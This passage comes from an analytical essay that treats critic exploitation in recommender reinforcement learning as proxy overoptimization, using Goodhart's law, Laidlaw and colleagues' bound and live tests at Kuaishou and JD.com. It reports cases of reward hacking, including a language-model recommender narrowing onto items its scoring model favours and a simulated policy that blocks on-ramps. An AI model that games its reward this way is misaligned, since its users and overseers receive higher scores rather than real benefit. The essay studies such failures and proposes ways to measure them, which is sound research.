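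Bootstrapping makes exploitation worse but isn't necessary for it, as the straight-line critic and Choi and colleagues' tests showed. The language-model curves are therefore best treated as the simpler case, without bootstrapping. A bootstrapped critic might reach its peak at a shorter distance, or at one that changes during training.

### Three gaps between the score and the user

Even if the two problems are the same, a recommender can serve its users badly for reasons that have nothing to do with the critic's accuracy. Three gaps separate the critic's score from the user's interests:

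- The prediction gap lies between the return that the critic predicts and the one the policy obtains.
- The reward gap lies between the reward that engineers designed and actual retention.
- The welfare gap lies between retention and what is good for the user.

Critic exploitation widens the prediction gap. A perfect critic would close that gap but leave the other two open, as RLUR's reward shows. The heavy user in the earlier example has a predicted return time of 2.5 hours, and the reward reaches its maximum of 3 when the actual return time is 7.5 hours. Suppose all such users come back after 5 hours under setting A of the fusion weights. Under setting B, 90% come back after 4 hours and 10% stay away for nine days.

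| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward (lower is better) | 2.00 | 1.74 |
| Average absence | 5 hours | about 25 hours |
| Back within a day | 100% | 90% |

A perfect critic would score B higher, because the cap counts nine days as 7.5 hours. Pessimism wouldn't help if the logs contained plenty of data on both settings, since there would be no uncertainty to penalise. A noisier critic might do less damage here, because its errors could hide B's advantage.

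If B were rare in the logs, a policy constraint would slow the move from A to B, but it would slow a move to an equally rare, better setting just as much. Constraints can limit the harm from a badly designed reward only by limiting change of every kind, and a platform that retrains daily on its own logs can still reach B in small steps. Closing the reward gap requires a different reward, such as one with a higher cap or a separate penalty for long absences.

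The welfare gap would remain even if the reward were retention itself. A visit someone regrets counts as much as one they value, and a person may open an app from habit while wishing they used it less. Kuaishou's 100 days of live data show that RLUR brought people back more often, but not whether they were glad to return. To find out, the platform would have to ask users or measure something other than their visits.

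The OpenAI curves have the same limit. They compare a proxy with the gold model that labelled its training data, and this comparison corresponds to the prediction gap. Gao and colleagues say that a mismatch between people's labels and what they want also causes overoptimization, and their setup leaves this mismatch out.

### Which kind of Goodhart's law applies

Manheim and Garrabrant's commonly used classification divides Goodhart's law into four kinds. Gao and colleagues applied it to reward models, and it also helps classify critics' errors.

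Regressional Goodhart is selection on noise, which is how maximisation bias arises. If the true values and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the part of a predicted gain that is real is

variance of true values / ( variance of true values + variance of errors ).

Suppose the true effects of different fusion weights on retention have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Then only about 1% of a predicted gain is real. That part is still positive, so this kind of error alone makes the gain much smaller than predicted but doesn't make retention worse. In this model, the true score never falls as the proxy rises.

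The fall comes mainly from extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation moves the policy into situations where the proxy's relationship with the goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues think extremal Goodhart accounts for most of the β term. The straight-line critic's prediction for a share of 1 is an extremal error, and so are most of the errors that policy constraints guard against.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy relies on a correlation that isn't causal. *DCEO*'s critic of long-term spending could make this error about the shopper who had already decided to buy a phone. Conservative methods don't reliably detect this error, because the misleading records may be plentiful and critics trained on them will give similar estimates. These methods therefore don't fully close even the prediction gap.

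Adversarial Goodhart requires a policy that actively manipulates the measure it is trained on. In 2022, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. It is hard to see how adversarial Goodhart could apply to an actor that outputs eight ranking weights, because the actor has no representation of the critic. Training moves it along the critic's gradient toward actions whose value the critic overestimates.

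Critic exploitation is thus mostly regressional and extremal Goodhart. Both kinds also occur in reward models, which supports treating critic exploitation and reward model overoptimization as the same problem.

### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a stricter test. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, self-driving cars earn reward for the average speed of traffic, which normally correlates with short journey times. The trained policy blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway can go faster.

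The critic in the content example passes the first part of the test because, over the logged shares, its predictions have a correlation of about 0.99 with true retention. The policy that maximises its predictions sets the share to 1 and gets 55% retention, compared with about 63% in the logs, so this counts as reward hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of hacking is narrower than overoptimization, though. A policy that stops at a share of 0.5 has gone past the best point but still beats the logs, so it wouldn't count as hacking. The unconstrained policy at Tencent News may be a real case of overoptimization without hacking, since it improved on the old system by less than the cautious policies did. The LinkedIn result comes closer to hacking, because without CQL's penalty, weekly active users fell below the old system's level. UWAC+TD3's split result counts as hacking only if the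 true reward gives enough weight to time in the app.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much true reward a policy is sure to gain:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain / σₚ − √( (1 − r²) × χ² ) ].

Here *r* is the correlation, σ and σₚ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy, and χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. In the content example, if a policy uses only the top tenth of the logged range, from 0.28 to 0.30, then χ² is 9. The formula guarantees a retention gain of at least 0.69 percentage points, and the actual gain is 0.78. For a share of 1, which the logs never contain, χ² is infinite and the formula guarantees nothing.

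The distance from the base policy has to cover the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of insulin dosing, policies that chose nearly the same doses as the base policy still led to very different glucose levels. Limiting only the change in actions gave no improvement over the base policy, even at the best penalty strength, while limiting the change in both situations and actions cut the base policy's losses by about a third. BatchRL-MTF and TD3+BC limit only the change in actions, and a small change in fusion weights at every request could likewise add up to a very different viewing history.

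On balance, critic exploitation is a case of proxy overoptimization, in which the misspecification comes from missing data and the policy's own training can make it worse. Laidlaw and colleagues reject the comparison with offline reinforcement learning. They call the settings "fundamentally different" because offline learning suffers from poor coverage, whereas their problem is a misspecified reward. They are right about the causes, which fit the distinction between the prediction gap and the reward gap. But their definition also covers learned proxies, which go wrong outside their training data much as critics do. The link is more exact because, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out, a critic's errors can act like extra rewards, so the actor is in effect maximising a misspecified reward.

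### Evidence from recommenders

Some recommenders now generate items with a language model and use a separate scoring model as the reward, which brings the two problems together in one system. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a recommender on the scores of a fixed model that predicts users' tastes from past purchases. On Amazon beauty products, the number of items it ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837, while its accuracy hardly changed. Training on random rewards left the number almost unchanged at 1,313, so the scores caused the drop.

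When the scoring model ranked the catalogue itself, it put 3,407 different items first, so it wasn't narrow. Li and colleagues traced the problem to each item's average score across all users. A policy trained on these averages alone put 32 items first, while one trained on the scores with the averages removed put 1,830 first. The policy had learned the part of the reward that is the same for everyone. On sports products, accuracy also fell, from 4.7% to 4.2%, so that result is a clearer case of overoptimization. These are offline tests, which have the usual bias toward policies that imitate the logs.

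Two papers from the Chinese retailer JD.com discuss how the scoring model performs on unfamiliar items. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a production ranking model to re-sort the items that a generator proposed. With 50 candidates, the ranking model moved the item the user chose up by 0.48 places on average, but with 128 it moved the item down by 0.28. They suggest that the longer list contains more items unlike those in the ranking model's training data.

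The ranker looked much better on hard cases, where the generator had placed the right item low. It moved those items up by 11.4 places out of 50. Part of this gain is a selection effect, because even a random order would have moved them up by about 5 places.

In *OxygenREC-v2*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the more general claim that an offline ranking model scores unfamiliar outputs unreliably, so a policy can raise its score without making better recommendations. They cite earlier research for this rather than measuring it. Their system has no reward model and instead gives credit for matching what users went on to click, add to a basket or buy. In live tests it raised sales value by 2.8% to 6.8% over the previous version. But the team also changed the training that comes before reinforcement learning, so the gain doesn't show how much harm the old reward did. A reward for matching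 logged items also favours imitation, as next-item tests do.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a more direct comparison, in which Kuaishou ran live tests of one model trained either with a learned reward model or with rewards calculated from real users' behaviour. The table shows changes on Kuaishou's main app and on Kuaishou Lite, relative to the first OneRec.

| Measure | Main app: reward model | Main app: user feedback | Lite: reward model | Lite: user feedback |
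|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.269% | +0.299% | +0.163% | +0.213% |
| Likes | +6.552% | +2.435% | +7.798% | +4.008% |
| Comments | +15.472% | +0.944% | +11.284% | +3.958% |

With the reward model, users liked and commented far more but spent slightly less time in the app. UWAC+TD3 had a similar result, except that it also increased time in the app. The report attributes the difference to how Kuaishou defined the rewards. The reward model combines several goals, while the feedback reward depends mainly on how long people watch. A policy that only exploited the model's errors would have raised predicted reactions without raising real ones, so the report's explanation is more likely.

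The report also says that rewards from user feedback avoid reward hacking. These rewards avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but the reward gap remains. A video earns a positive reward if the user watches it long enough compared with past videos of similar length, and a negative one if the user explicitly dislikes it. In a test where OneRec-V2 handled every request, time in the app rose by 0.405%, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% on the main app. The reward assigned no value to those views, and the report calls the trend concerning.

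Another of its tests varied the coverage of the training data. With feedback rewards and only the older system's recommendations as training data, comments on the main app fell by 5.0%. When the training data also included OneRec's own recommendations, with about the same number of examples, comments rose by 6.4%. This supports collecting data with the policy being trained.

### The missing experiment

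Neither Kuaishou's comparison nor the live tests at Tencent and LinkedIn show how predicted and real outcomes diverge as a policy moves away from its logs. The live tests compare finished policies, so each policy shows the divergence at only one distance from the logs. Researchers could use an approach like the OpenAI study's to measure it at other distances.

A platform would train a series of policies on one log with the same kind of critic, loosening the constraint a little each time. It would then assign each policy to a random group of users for several weeks, and plot predicted and realised retention against distance from the behaviour policy. For normally distributed fusion weights, the KL divergence at one request is half the sum of the squared shifts, with each shift measured in standard deviations. If all eight of RLUR's weights shift by one standard deviation, the divergence is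 4 and *d* is 2. The platform should also record how much users' viewing histories have changed, for the reason the insulin simulation illustrates.

If predictions keep rising while realised retention rises and then falls, the recommender shows the overoptimization curve. If realised retention levels off without falling, the critic's errors are mostly regressional, and strict constraints may be limiting gains while providing little protection. Repeating the series with a critic that predicts only the next return time, without bootstrapping, would show whether bootstrapping makes retention peak closer to the logged behaviour.

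Measuring the small differences near the peak would require very large groups of users. The platform could test the policies closest to the logs first and stop when users begin to stay away longer. It could also start with a cheaper version that uses a detailed user model as the gold model. That model would be used only to generate the logs and evaluate the finished policies.

The same users could provide evidence on the other gaps. If RLUR's capped reward kept improving at a distance where fewer people returned the next day, the reward gap would be causing the harm. A survey asking people whether their time in the app was well spent could show a third curve, which might peak before retention does.
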